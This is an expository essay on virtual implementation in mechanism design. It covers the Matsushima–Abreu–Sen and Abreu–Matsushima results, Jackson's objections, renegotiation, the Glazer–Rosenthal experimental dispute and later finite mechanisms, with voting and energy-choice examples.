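Expected utility lets the planner detect changes in preferences that don't alter anyone's ranking of the alternatives. Suppose one player ranks a first, b second and c last in two states, with utilities of 1 for a and 0 for c. The states differ only in the player's utility from b, which is 0.3 in the first and 0.7 in the second. The planner wants a in the first state and b, as a compromise, in the second.

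A player whose utility from b is 0.3 would rather toss a coin between a and c, which is worth 0.5, than have b for certain, while a player whose utility from b is 0.7 would rather have b. The planner can use this difference by moving 0.002 of probability from each of a and c to b in the mixed version of a, which changes (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) into (0.978, 0.014, 0.008). The player's expected utility changes by 0.004u(b) − 0.002, which is −0.0008 in the first state and +0.0008 in the second. If the players all claim to be in the first state when they are in the second, this player can gain by asking for the new lottery.

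This extension is much bigger than the one from Borda's rule to its neighbours. If a mechanism could use only sure outcomes, it could not distinguish these two states under any solution concept, because the players would rank every pair of available outcomes the same way in both. But the planner has to assume that expected utility holds for very small probabilities, which is a stronger assumption than monotone preferences.

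### Outcomes the planner cannot risk

The proof gives every alternative some probability, even those that might be illegal or disastrous. If the planner can't accept even a small chance of some alternatives, the theorem no longer applies in general. *Virtual Nash Implementation with Admissible Supports* allows only certain alternatives to have positive probability in equilibrium, and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for virtual implementation that restricts the rule and the permitted alternatives jointly.

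In the voting example, suppose b is unacceptable whenever a is the right choice, so the planner can mix a only with c. Every lottery that voter 3 could ask for then gives b at least as high a probability as the current one does. When voter 3's ranking changes from b, c, a to c, b, a, b becomes less attractive relative to c, so any such lottery that voter 3 turned down before is still unattractive. No test lottery exists, and the planner has the same problem as at ε = 0. A planner who can tolerate a 1% chance of b avoids this problem, so how useful the theorem is in practice depends a good deal on how bad the worst alternatives are.

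Some planners could use a simpler device than Maskin's mechanism. Núñez and Pivato, in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, compare this device with random tax audits. To adapt the Borda rule, the planner asks voters for their rankings and applies the rule with probability 1 − q. With probability q, the planner instead picks one voter and two candidates at random, and elects whichever of the two that voter ranked higher. A false ranking can only hurt a voter under the random procedure, and it can help under the Borda rule only if the election is nearly tied.

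With N voters, each has a q/N chance of being checked. Honesty is the better strategy only if that chance is large compared with the chance of a near-tie. In an electorate of a million with q = 0.03, a voter's chance of being checked is 3 in 100 million. If the voter thinks the chance of a near-tie is 1 in a billion, the check is 30 times as likely. Núñez and Pivato assume that the chance of a near-tie falls faster than 1/N as the electorate grows, so q can go to zero while voters remain honest.

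Their scheme requires much less of voters, who don't have to know one another's preferences or guess correctly how others will vote. But the planner can't choose q freely. With three voters, near-ties are common, so q would have to be large. The theorem of Matsushima, Abreu and Sen, by contrast, allows any positive ε for three players, provided they all know the state.

### Two players

With two players, the planner cannot tell who has dissented. Suppose the players have equilibrium messages for state θ, which produce a, and others for state θ′, which produce a′. If player 1 sends the message for θ while player 2 sends the one for θ′, the true state could be θ′, with player 1 deviating, or θ, with player 2 deviating. Maskin and Sjostrom explain that the outcome of these mismatched messages must therefore deter both deviations. Player 1 must not prefer it to a′ in θ′, and player 2 must not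 prefer it to a in θ.

The energy authority could meet this requirement with coal, but King Solomon can't meet it, even approximately, if his only options are to give the baby to Ann, give it to Beth, or cut it in half. Suppose a mechanism almost always gave the baby to its true mother. Ann could send her equilibrium message for the state in which she is the mother, while Beth sends hers for the state in which Beth is the mother.

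If Ann is the mother, Beth has deviated. As the impostor, Beth ranks giving the baby to Ann last of the three outcomes, so the only way to avoid rewarding her is to give the baby to Ann with probability close to 1. If Beth is the mother, Ann has deviated, and by the same reasoning the baby must go to Beth with probability close to 1. Solomon can't do both after the same pair of messages. A smaller ε makes the conflict worse, because both probabilities must then be even closer to 1. The obstacle would disappear if Solomon could threaten something that both women rank last whoever the mother is, such as a severe punishment for both.

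Some two-player social choice functions are not virtually implementable. Sen and Abreu give a simple necessary and sufficient condition for virtual implementation, whereas the corresponding conditions for exact implementation are rather complex. In most economic settings a suitable punishment exists anyway, because the planner can leave both players with nothing.

Babichenko and Schulman (2015), in *Pareto Efficient Nash Implementation Via Approval Voting*, show that approval voting can sometimes replace a more elaborate mechanism when there are two players. Each player approves any number of alternatives, and the planner picks at random among those with the most approvals. The aim is to avoid *Pareto inefficient* outcomes, where another alternative would be better for both players. Exact implementation would require dictatorship if preferences were unrestricted.

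| | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's utility | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2/3 |
| Player 2's utility | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 2/3 |

If player 1 approves w and z, and player 2 approves x and z, then z wins. Both would prefer y, but if only one of them also approves it, z is still the only alternative with two approvals. Each player therefore does equally well whether or not they approve y, and the outcome can remain z.

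Babichenko and Schulman change the rule for when the players agree on at least one alternative. With probability 1 − δ, the planner picks among the alternatives that both approve, as before. With a small probability δ, it picks at random from all those that at least one of them approves. In that case, player 1 expects the average of w, x and z, about 0.56. Adding y raises the average to about 0.64. Player 1 now has a strict reason to approve y whether or not player 2 does, and the same holds for player 2.

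Once both approve y, at least one of them gains by withdrawing approval from z, so that z no longer shares the main draw with y. In every equilibrium without randomised strategies, y is then the only alternative that both approve. With δ = 0.03, each player's expected payoff is about 0.892, close to the 0.9 from getting y for certain.

Babichenko and Schulman prove that, for any set of utilities, the modified vote has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and that no alternative would improve on such an equilibrium by more than δ for both players. The players only have to say yes or no to each alternative, and the method uses no integer games. Babichenko and Schulman also show that modifying approval voting cannot achieve this with three or more players.

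## Jackson's survey and his objections to virtual implementation

Matthew Jackson's *A Crash Course in Implementation Theory* began as lectures at a NATO Advanced Study Institute on game theory and resource allocation, held at Stony Brook, New York, in July 1997. Caltech issued a working paper in 1999, and the journal *Social Choice and Welfare* published the final version in 2001. Jackson calls it an introduction rather than a survey. It covers the fundamental results quickly, from dominant strategies to Nash equilibrium and the ways around monotonicity, so that it can reach questions that were still open. Several of these concern what makes a mechanism credible, which Jackson had already studied in work on dominated strategies and bounded mechanisms.

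Jackson objects to what the theorem of Matsushima, Abreu and Sen assumes about the planner, the players and whoever has to carry out the result, but he doesn't dispute the theorem itself.

### Whether close lotteries are close enough

The theorem measures the closeness of two lotteries by probabilities alone, regardless of how bad each alternative is. Jackson objects that lotteries can be close in this sense but not for a society that cares about what actually happens. For example, a 97% chance of oil is equally close to oil for certain whether the other 3% is coal or a reactor accident.

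A planner who maximises expected utility can answer this by choosing a smaller ε. Suppose coal is worth 1 less than oil and an accident 1,000 less. A 3% chance of coal lowers expected utility by 0.03, while a 3% chance of an accident lowers it by 30. Cutting the chance of an accident to 0.003% reduces that loss to 0.03 as well. With a finite number of alternatives, none of them infinitely bad, some ε is always small enough to keep the expected loss acceptable.

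The objection is stronger against a planner who doesn't average in this way. A court that knows a defendant is innocent can't treat a one-in-a-million chance of conviction as nearly an acquittal. Repeated use of the mechanism also matters, because an authority that makes 100 decisions, each with a 3% chance of coal, has a 95% chance of supplying coal at least once.

One remedy is to give the small probability only to outcomes that society would accept, but this can leave the planner without a test lottery, as in the voting example when b was unacceptable. In *Virtual Nash implementation with admissible support*, Bochet and Maniquet (2010) examine two lists of permitted outcomes: the efficient alternatives, and the individually rational ones, which nobody ranks below some status quo.

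The two lists can have very different effects. In the voting example where voter 3's ranking changes from b, c, a to c, b, a, voter 1 ranks the candidates a, b, c and voter 2 ranks them c, a, b. The voters disagree about every pair of candidates both before and after the change, so all three candidates are efficient and the planner can mix them as before. But if b is the status quo, only b is individually rational, because voter 3 ranks a below b and voter 1 ranks c below b in both cases. This excludes even the candidates that the rule selects.

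A cautious planner might prefer to use the status quo as the only alternative to the desired outcome. Artemov (2014), in *An impossibility result for virtual implementation with status quo*, shows that if the planner may deliver only the desired outcome or the status quo in equilibrium, and the status quo is the same in every state, then any implementable social choice function that respects unanimity has a dictator. The dictator gets her favourite outcome whenever everyone prefers it to the status quo.

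The way test lotteries are built suggests why this restriction is so severe. If the current lottery contains only a and the status quo, the planner can take probability only from those two. So when players' reports reveal only rankings, the planner can detect that some alternative has moved above a or the status quo, but not that two others have switched places.

The planner could also insist on a sure outcome in equilibrium and threaten lotteries only when players deviate. Bochet (2006), in *Nash implementation with lottery mechanisms*, shows that with strict preferences, Maskin's monotonicity is then necessary and sufficient for implementation. This improves on Maskin's result by dropping the no-veto-power condition. But plurality, Borda and Copeland once again can't be implemented. For those rules at least, implementation in Nash equilibrium depends on the small chance of an unwanted outcome.

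Some economists have replaced the small probability with a short delay. Artemov (2006), in *Imminent Nash Implementation as a Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*, has the planner deliver the desired outcome after an arbitrarily short delay, so nobody receives the wrong one. Artemov (2015), in *Time and Nash implementation*, finds that a monotonicity condition still determines which rules the planner can implement, whether the equilibrium delay is zero, vanishingly small or fixed.

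*Virtual Repeated Implementation* (Chambers, 2003) shows that a planner who makes the same decision repeatedly can implement any rule that uses every alternative for some positive share of the time, however small. Over 1,000 days, for example, the energy authority might burn coal for ten. This works well for fuels because the authority can switch back. It would be a bad idea for irreversible choices, because the scheme is certain to use the worst alternative, whereas a lottery will probably avoid it.

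### Enforcing an outcome that nobody wants

Alice and Bob's two-by-two mechanism gives them a 3% chance of coal in state 1. If the draw comes up coal, Alice, Bob and the authority would all rather have oil. Jackson objects that virtual implementation needs someone to enforce that outcome even when everyone would prefer to renegotiate.

Renegotiation is also a problem for exact implementation, but usually only when somebody has deviated. Maskin and Moore (1999) explain in *Implementation and Renegotiation* that people who write a contract presumably want its equilibrium outcomes to be efficient, so they have nothing to renegotiate in equilibrium. The contract includes bad outcomes only as punishments. In virtual implementation, the players can face an outcome they would all like to undo even when everyone has behaved as intended.

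Maskin and Moore model renegotiation by replacing each outcome of the mechanism with the one the players would agree on instead. They assume that the players can predict this agreement, that it is efficient, and that it leaves nobody worse off than the original outcome would. The planner must then check whether the mechanism still works with these replacements.

In the fuel example, the answer depends on who has the bargaining power. In state 1, oil is the only fuel that both consumers prefer to coal. In state 2, both prefer oil and nuclear to coal, but Alice likes oil best of the three and Bob likes nuclear best. If Alice can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, they switch from coal to oil in both states, and the mechanism turns into this one.

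| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | oil | oil |
| Alice: Bottom | oil with probability 0.97, nuclear with probability 0.03 | nuclear |

Alice prefers oil to nuclear in both states, so she always picks Top. The authority gets oil in state 2, where it wanted nuclear.

If Bob makes the offers, the players renegotiate coal to oil in state 1 and to nuclear in state 2. In state 1 Alice still picks Top, which now gives oil for certain. In state 2 her two rows give the same results, and Bob picks Right to get nuclear. The authority then gets what it wants in both states, which no mechanism could achieve in Nash equilibrium without renegotiation. So renegotiation doesn't always harm the planner, but a planner who can't prevent it has to know how the players would bargain.

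Maskin and Moore distinguish two ways renegotiation can damage a mechanism. It can soften a punishment until it no longer deters anyone, or it can remove the difference in preferences that the planner was using to tell the states apart. They conclude from a buyer–seller example that softened punishments are typically the more serious problem. But when Alice has the bargaining power, renegotiation damages the fuel mechanism in the second way, because she no longer faces a choice between coal and nuclear. Virtual implementation seems especially vulnerable to the loss of preference differences, because its test lotteries depend on them.

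The planner can avoid some of these difficulties by mixing only efficient alternatives, as Bochet and Maniquet allow. If the planner draws b in the three-voter example, no other candidate is better for all three voters, so they won't agree on a replacement unless they can pay one another. The energy authority can't use this remedy if it must rely only on the consumers' rankings. The only change in those rankings between the two states is that Alice moves nuclear above coal, and the authority can detect this only by offering her mixtures with different amounts of coal. Coal is inefficient in both states, so efficient mixtures contain none.

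Lotteries can also help the planner deal with renegotiation. Suppose two players have £100 to divide, and each values an amount x at √x. An even chance of everything or nothing is worth 5 to each, while £50 for certain is worth about 7.1. The coin toss therefore punishes both players, but they can't renegotiate once the coin has landed, because the player with all the money would lose by sharing it. Maskin and Moore use lotteries this way to punish two players at once.

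This only works if the players can't renegotiate before the toss, since they would both agree to split the money instead. It also requires the players to be somewhat risk-averse. If they valued money in proportion to its amount, the toss would be worth as much to them as an equal split, so it wouldn't be a punishment.

Renegotiation is less of an obstacle with three or more players. Maskin and Sjostrom explain that the planner can punish two players by giving some of their goods to a third, who has no reason to give them back. Neeman and Pavlov (2010), in *Renegotiation-proof Mechanism Design*, find that renegotiation-proof mechanisms can reach every efficient allocation when there are three or more players. With two, the mechanisms can reach only those in which the payments between the players add up to zero and give each player an incentive to maximise their joint benefit. Burkart (1993),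 in *Renegotiation -and coalition- proof virtual Nash implementation*, had already studied virtual implementation when players can renegotiate and act together in groups.

Jackson's point still partly holds, since these results limit the outcomes or the number of players. But other kinds of implementation also need enforcement. In other work from 2001, Jackson and Thomas Palfrey let any player veto the mechanism's outcome and impose a fallback. Maskin and Sjostrom report that when the fallback is to keep one's endowment, the planner can no longer implement even the constrained Walrasian rule, which satisfies monotonicity and needs no small probabilities.

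Maskin and Sjostrom note that after an unexpected message, the planner too may want to abandon the rules it announced. With virtual implementation, the planner is also tempted after expected ones. In state 1, the authority can infer from Top and Left that oil is the right fuel, so it would rather skip the draw. If Alice suspects that the authority will always replace coal with oil, she faces the same choices as when she had the bargaining power, and she picks Top in both states.

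A smaller ε makes such cheating harder to catch. An honest authority with a 3% chance of coal would get through 100 draws without coal about 5% of the time, so a run of oil that long would look suspicious. With a 0.03% chance, a run would have to last about 10,000 draws to be as suspicious. A planner who wants a very small ε therefore needs a way to prove that the draw is genuine, such as holding it in public.

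### Preferences that are not linear in probabilities

Jackson also points out that the theorem needs either preferences that are linear in probabilities, as in expected utility, or a rule that depends only on how players rank the basic alternatives. It needs linearity when the rule responds to strength of preference, because the proof requires that any change in a player's preferences appear near the lottery the planner needs to test. If preferences are not linear, the change may appear only far from that lottery.

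Suppose one player ranks a first, b second and c last in both states. The planner wants a in state 1 and b, as a compromise, in state 2, and nobody else's preferences differ between the states. The player values a lottery at

V = p_a + v(p_b),

where p_a and p_b are the probabilities of a and b. In state 1, v(p_b) = 0.3p_b. In state 2, v is the same as long as p_b is at most 0.5, but above that it rises faster, with v(p_b) = 0.15 + 0.9(p_b − 0.5). The player's feelings about b therefore differ between the states only when b is more likely than not.

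| Lottery over a, b and c | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| b for certain | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Even chance of a or c | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixed version of a: (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| With more b: (0.978, 0.014, 0.008) | 0.9822 | 0.9822 |

The player's preferences over lotteries do change, because b for certain is worse than the coin toss in state 1 and better in state 2. If the player maximized expected utility, the planner could detect such a change by offering the lottery in the last row, but here the player turns it down in both states.

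No other lottery works either. A lottery has different values in the two states only if it gives b a probability above 0.5, and in state 2 every such lottery is worth less than 0.65, so the player would never give up 0.983 for one. The same argument applies to any lottery close enough to a, so the planner can't virtually implement the rule.

The player's preferences are still monotone, since moving probability to a higher-ranked alternative always raises V. The objection therefore doesn't apply to rules that use only rankings, such as Borda's. Some other rules can also be implemented despite the curvature. If preferences are smooth, small changes in a lottery have nearly linear effects, so the planner can build a test lottery whenever the rates at which the player would trade small probabilities differ between the states. In the example these rates are the same near a, and the planner can't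 know whether they differ in a real case without studying how people value lotteries.

*Implementation without Expected Utility* (Matsushima, 2018) obtains exact implementation with three or more players without assuming expected utility or that players value money independently of everything else. However, it makes a large concession by assuming that the state becomes verifiable after the planner has chosen the outcome. If the planner could verify the state beforehand, it could simply choose the right outcome, as Maskin and Moore observe about implementation in general. Verification afterwards still leaves a real problem, because the planner must act on the players' reports before it can check them against the facts. The assumption may suit a construction contract in which defects eventually show, but it is hard to see how it would apply to voters' private rankings of candidates.

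### Gains too small to matter to the players

The theorem also requires players to act on very small probabilities. In the fuel example, suppose Alice's utilities in state 2 are 1 for gas, 0.8 for oil, 0.1 for nuclear and 0 for coal. If she expects Bob to pick Left, Top is worth 0.97 × 0.8 = 0.776 to her and Bottom is worth 0.779. The authority needs her to choose Bottom, but she gains only 0.3% of the difference between her best and worst outcomes by doing so.

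If Alice ignores gains below 0.01, she may pick Top, even though this lowers her payoff by 0.003. Bob, expecting Top, then picks Left, and the authority gets oil with probability 0.97 in a state where it wanted nuclear with certainty.

The planner can respond by raising the probability. To give Alice a gain of 0.01, the authority would have to raise the chance of coal in state 1 from 3% to 10%. In the voting example, where b and c differ by 0.4 for voter 3, a gain of 0.01 from the test lottery requires an ε of 0.15, so someone other than the intended winner takes office 10% of the time. With ten candidates and the same construction, ε would have to be 0.5. Moving all of b's probability to c, instead of half of it, would only halve these figures. The theorem allows any positive ε, but if players ignore small gains, ε has a minimum, which may be too high for the result to count as an approximation.

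How serious this is depends on why players ignore small gains. If Alice doesn't bother to work out which choice is better, higher stakes will help. In an auction worth a billion dollars, 0.003 of the stakes is $3 million, and bidders will hire someone to do the calculation. But if she treats a 3% chance as no chance, raising the stakes changes nothing. Experiments are needed to find out which of these describes real players. Small gains also make it easy for outsiders to interfere, since a bribe worth 0.004 to Alice is enough to reverse her choice.

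Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, rely instead on another small motive, an arbitrarily small preference for telling the truth. With at least two players, a simple mechanism can then implement any social choice function exactly if the planner can punish players in a suitably separable way. Holden and colleagues contrast this with the mechanisms of Abreu and Matsushima, which depend critically on the linearity of expected utility.

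If players care about honesty, near-indifference may even help the planner, because someone who regards two reports as equally good will send the true one. Under this proposal, however, the planner still has to rely on a motive that may be as weak as the gains it replaces, and other weak motives can work against it. A voter who slightly prefers honesty may also slightly prefer to please a friend, and the planner cannot tell from the mechanism which preference is stronger.

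## The Abreu–Matsushima mechanism

The short proof of virtual implementation used Maskin's integer game, which excluded disagreements only because the players had no best response to them. Abreu and Matsushima virtually implement any social choice function without an integer game, using a mechanism that gives each player finitely many messages. Their result requires three or more players, finitely many possible states and very weak conditions on preferences.

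Abreu and Matsushima use the *iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies*. This procedure deletes every strictly dominated strategy, then every strategy that is strictly dominated in the smaller game that remains, and repeats until no strictly dominated strategies are left. In their mechanism, only honest strategies survive. Players in a Nash equilibrium never use a deleted strategy, even when they randomise, so honesty is also the only Nash equilibrium. The mechanism therefore avoids the bad randomised equilibria of the modulo game.

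### The parts of the mechanism

Each of the n players fills in a form with an *initial report* of their own preferences, followed by K *later reports* of the whole state. All players submit their forms at the same time, so the reports are ordered only on the page, not in time. The planner combines the initial reports into a *reference state* and then draws the outcome as follows.

1. With probability ε/n for each player, only that player's initial report counts. The planner gives a lottery chosen to suit the preferences in it.
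2. With probability (1 − ε − ε²)/K for each later report, only the players' answers to that report count. If all of them, or all but one, name the same state, the outcome is whatever the rule selects there. Otherwise it is a fixed fallback.
3. With probability ε²/n for each player, the planner gives a lottery that the player likes, unless this player was the first to depart from the reference state. In that case the planner gives a worse one.

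A player is the first to depart if they name a state other than the reference state and nobody else does so in an earlier report. Several players can be first together, and then each gets the worse lottery, so the third part works as a small fine for departing first.

The first part makes honesty strictly best in the initial report. For rankings, Matsushima (2002) gives an example of suitable lotteries in *Stability and Implementation via Simple Mechanisms In the Complete Information Environments*. With four fuels, the planner gives the player's reported favourite a probability of 0.4, the second 0.3, the third 0.2 and the last 0.1. A false ranking moves probability from fuels the player likes more to ones they like less.

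If two possible preferences rank the outcomes the same way but differ in strength, the planner needs other lotteries to tell them apart. The planner can find a pair of lotteries that the two preferences rank in opposite ways, such as "b for certain" and an even chance of a or c, and can do this for every two preferences the player might have. The planner then picks one of these pairs at random and gives the player whichever lottery the reported preferences favour. Honesty is never worse than lying, whichever pair is picked, and for every lie there is at least one pair where honesty is strictly better.

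The worse lotteries must be less likely than the players' own lotteries. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a false initial report makes the player's own lottery worse by at least δ. Lying then lowers the player's expected utility by at least εδ/n. It can also change the reference state and so affect who receives the worse lotteries, but these have a total probability of ε², so the player can gain at most ε² this way. Honesty is therefore strictly better if ε is less than δ/n.

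The fine must in turn outweigh anything a player could gain from a single later report. If the worse lottery lowers the player's utility by g, this requires

ε²g/n > (1 − ε − ε²)/K.

The planner can always satisfy this condition by raising K, but with three players, ε = 0.01 and g = 1, that takes nearly 30,000 later reports.

A fine in the form of a lottery also affects the other players, who may care about the outcome. The argument works if the change that hurts the first player to depart hurts nobody else. When two players have identical preferences over lotteries, no such change exists, so the planner would need money or something else that only one player cares about. Money also makes the argument easier to follow.

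### A fine of 0.02 and 100 reports

In the original energy problem, the authority wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Suppose that Carol, whose preferences are the same in both states, joins Alice and Bob, and that the players have these utilities.

| | Gas | Oil | Coal | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, state 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Bob, state 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Alice, state 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
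| Bob, state 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Carol, both states | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose state 2 is the true state. Bob and Carol would both rather have oil than gas, so they have a common interest in claiming that it is state 1.

If the authority took a majority vote on the state and charged liars a fine worth 0.02, Bob and Carol could both name state 1 and get oil. Bob would gain 0.4 and Carol 0.3, far more than the fine, and neither would want to switch back alone. The authority could raise the fine above 0.4, or it could keep the small fine and divide the decision into small pieces.

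The mechanism gives Alice's initial report a 4% chance of deciding the fuel. She gets oil if she reports her state 1 preferences and nuclear if she reports her state 2 preferences. Bob's initial report also has a 4% chance, and he gets nuclear if he reports his state 1 preferences and gas if he reports his state 2 preferences. Carol needs no initial report because her preferences never change. The remaining 92% is divided equally among 100 later reports, each with a 0.92% chance of deciding the fuel by majority. The first player to depart from the reference state pays the fine of 0.02, and if several players tie for first, each pays it.

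**Round 1.** A false initial report lowers Alice's expected payoff by 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 and Bob's by 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024. It can save either of them at most the fine of 0.02, and it doesn't affect the outcome in the other 92% of cases. False initial reports are therefore strictly dominated. Once they are eliminated, the reference state is state 2.

In round 2, anyone who names state 1 in the first later report pays the fine for certain, since nobody can depart earlier. Suppose Bob expects Carol to name state 1 there. If he names it too, he shifts 0.92% of the outcome from gas to oil, which is worth 0.0092 × 0.4, or about 0.004. If he names state 2, only Carol departs first, and Bob saves 0.02. He can still name state 1 in the other 99 reports without paying anything.

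Suppose instead that Bob is sure Alice and Carol will both name state 2 in the first later report. His answer then has no effect on the fuel, so he gains nothing by departing there. He does better to name state 2 up to and including the first report where he thinks somebody else might depart. If somebody does depart there, he avoids the fine and gives up at most 0.0092. If he is sure nobody else will ever depart, he does better to name state 2 in all 100 reports and never pay the fine.

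Naming state 1 in the first later report is therefore not a best response to any belief. By a standard result, every strategy that does so is strictly dominated, possibly by a mixed strategy. The same reasoning applies to Alice and Carol.

**Round 3.** Nobody now departs in the first later report, so anyone who names state 1 in the second is certain to pay the fine. The same comparison as before then eliminates every strategy that names state 1 in the second report.

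Each further round removes lies from one more report. After 101 rounds, the players name state 2 in every report and nobody pays a fine. Because Bob's initial report also leads to gas, the authority gets gas with probability 0.96 and nuclear with probability 0.04. In state 1, the same mechanism gives oil with probability 0.96 and nuclear with 0.04.

The argument works only if each later report decides less than 0.02 of the outcome, so 47 reports would be enough and 100 leave a margin. To cut the chance of nuclear to 0.04%, the authority would have to make the initial reports 100 times less likely to count. Bob would then lose only 0.00024 by lying in his initial report, so the fine would have to be smaller than that. With a fine of 0.0002, the authority would need about 5,000 later reports. Matsushima notes this drawback of the 1992 mechanism, whose set of messages grows without limit as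 the largest permitted fine shrinks.

### Glazer and Rosenthal's objection

Dividing the decision into pieces doesn't reduce what Bob and Carol could gain together. If both named state 1 in all 100 later reports, Bob would end up 0.348 better off than under honesty and Carol 0.256, even after each paid the fine. To get these gains, both would have to ignore the deletion argument, which is that Bob would do slightly better by waiting one report before he lied, Carol would then do better by waiting until after Bob, and so on down the form.

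Glazer and Rosenthal (1992) made this kind of objection in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, using a game in which two players each choose red or blue. *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms* (Sefton and Yavaş, 1996) describes the game and the dispute it started.

| | Other plays red | Other plays blue |
|---|---|---|
| You play red | 480 each | 0 each |
| You play blue | 0 each | 240 each |

Both red and blue are equilibria, but most people would expect red. Suppose the planner wants blue. It asks each player for a sequence of T choices, pays 1/T of the amounts in the table for each matching pair, and fines whoever plays red first. If both first play red at the same point, both pay the fine. If the fine exceeds 480/T, deletion leaves only the all-blue sequence. Both sides of the dispute discussed T = 100, for which any fine above 4.8 is enough.

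With a fine of 5, two players who choose red throughout get 475 each, while two who follow the deletion argument get 240 each. The best reply to red throughout is one blue followed by 99 reds, which earns 475.2. The deletion argument starts from that gain of 0.2. Glazer and Rosenthal suspected that players "would abandon the logic of iterated dominance in favor of the focal point".

A little doubt about the other player makes this sensible. Suppose a player thinks the other will choose either red throughout or blue throughout. Without a fine, all red is better than all blue if the chance that the other chooses red is above 33.3%. The fine of 5 raises that threshold only to 34.0%. The fine creates a strict incentive to delay red by one step but hardly changes the choice between the two complete plans.

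In *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal* (1992), Abreu and Matsushima replied that conventional decision theory already accepts iterative reasoning. They also answered a criticism based on paradoxes of *common knowledge of rationality*, the assumption that all players are rational, all know this, all know that the others know it, and so on. In games where players take turns, a player may see someone make a move that no rational player would make, and then not know what to expect next. The players in Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism all move at once, so they never see such a move.

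This deals with the paradoxes, but it gives Bob no reason to believe that Carol will carry out 100 steps of reasoning or expect him to do the same. The first round requires only that players be rational. Each later round requires them to be sure of one more layer of what others know about others. A larger T lets the planner use a smaller fine, but it adds more of these layers, so the prediction depends on more demanding assumptions.

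The two sides disagreed about what people would do, and Sefton and Yavaş later tested this in the laboratory. When they divided the game into 8 or 12 pieces, enough for deletion to leave only blue, very few players chose blue throughout. The example is unusually hard for the planner, who wants both players to give up half their money. According to Sefton and Yavaş, neither side doubted that the mechanism could lead players to an equilibrium better for both players. The fuel example falls in between, because lying would help Bob and Carol but hurt Alice.

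### Shorter arguments

Letting players move in turn can make the reasoning easier. *Virtual Implementation in Backwards Induction* (Glazer and Perry, 1994) turns the mechanism into a finite game in which everyone sees all earlier moves. Players can then work backwards from the last move, and almost any social choice function is still virtually implementable. Working backwards may be more natural than deleting whole strategies, but the sequential game can't be defended on the grounds that nobody ever sees an irrational move.

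Another way is to assume more about the players' motives. The mechanism of Holden and colleagues assumes that players slightly prefer honesty, and it needs only two rounds of deletion.

Matsushima drops deletion and uses a much shorter form. The players sit in a circle, and each reports only their own preferences and those of their two neighbours. Three players therefore report on each player, and whatever at least two of them say becomes the "public opinion" about that player. If there is a public opinion about everybody, the planner applies the rule to it with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε, the planner picks a player at random and gives a lottery that suits that player's report about their own preferences. If there is no public opinion about somebody, player 1 gets the best available outcome according to player 1's own report. A lone player who contradicts the public opinion about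 a neighbour pays a small fine.

In this model, players change their messages one at a time and may switch to any message that is at least as good as their current one. Matsushima proves that such switches can lead from any starting point to honesty, but never away from it. This holds provided that, in every state, at least one other player prefers player 1's favourite outcome to the intended one by no more than the fine, if at all.

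Ties help the planner here because, when there is no public opinion about somebody, many changes of message don't affect the outcome, so players can drift towards honest reports without losing anything. The result depends on this drift. A best-response agent that always keeps its current message in a tie is rational by the usual definition, but it could leave the group stuck. If players may switch only to best responses, Matsushima's proof needs at least four players and a slightly longer message, in which each player also names 0 or 1.

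### Exact implementation and rules with several outcomes

The 1992 mechanism always leaves some chance of an unwanted outcome, because the initial reports must sometimes affect the result. Abreu and Matsushima (1994), in *Exact Implementation*, remove that chance for three or more players when the planner can randomise and impose arbitrarily small fines. A finite mechanism can then implement any social choice function exactly, but players must also delete weakly dominated strategies.

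The fuel example suggests why strict dominance is no longer enough. If the authority used Alice's and Bob's initial reports only when the players' reports conflicted, honest players would get gas for certain in state 2. But a false initial report would not make Alice or Bob worse off as long as no conflict arose, so it would be at most weakly dominated. When players delete weakly dominated strategies, the order of deletion can affect which strategies survive. Abreu and Matsushima's mechanisms avoid this problem, though Maskin and Sjostrom point out that the mechanisms may still need many rounds.

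Full implementation of a rule that selects several outcomes requires an equilibrium near each of them, but if deletion leaves each player with one strategy, it leaves only one outcome. Jain and Lombardi modify the 1992 mechanism to allow for such rules. The later version of their work, *Virtual implementation by bounded mechanisms* (2019), shows that with at least three players and a condition on preferences, every rule is virtually implementable in Nash equilibrium, including equilibria in which players randomise. Their mechanism is *bounded*, meaning that every dominated strategy is dominated by some undominated one. This excludes mechanisms in which each strategy is worse than the next in an endless chain. *Continuous virtual implementation* (Jain and Lombardi, 2021) obtains a similar result with a finite mechanism when players are only nearly certain of one another's preferences.

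### A finite mechanism for monotonic rules

*Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) returns to exact implementation in Nash equilibrium. It assumes the planner can use lotteries and money, and that a player's utility is the value of the outcome plus any money received. With two or more players, a finite mechanism can then exactly implement a social choice function, with no bad equilibria even in randomised strategies, if and only if the function satisfies Maskin's monotonicity.

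Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Chen and colleagues cite an example from Jackson's 1992 work with two players and a monotonic function that, in one of two states, selects an outcome both players rank last. Without lotteries and money, every finite mechanism that works when players don't randomise also has a bad equilibrium in which they do. Adding lotteries and arbitrarily small payments is enough to remove that equilibrium.

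In Chen and colleagues' mechanism, each player reports their own preferences and the whole state. The planner picks two players at random and uses the second player's report to check the first's. If both name the same state and the second player's reported preferences give no reason to object, the planner chooses the outcome the rule selects in that state. If they do give a reason, the planner delivers the test outcome that monotonicity provides. After an objection or a disagreement about the state, the planner also uses, with a small probability, lotteries that make it strictly best for players to report their own preferences honestly. Players pay fines when their reports of the state conflict.

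Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol all name state 1 when the true state is state 2. As in Maskin's mechanism, Alice gains by objecting and getting nuclear, and here she objects by reporting her true preferences. Her objection brings in the lotteries, which give everyone a strict reason to be honest about their own preferences. The fines then lead each player to report the state that matches what the others say about themselves. Everyone must therefore name state 2, which contradicts the assumption. In equilibrium nobody objects, so the planner uses neither fines nor lotteries.

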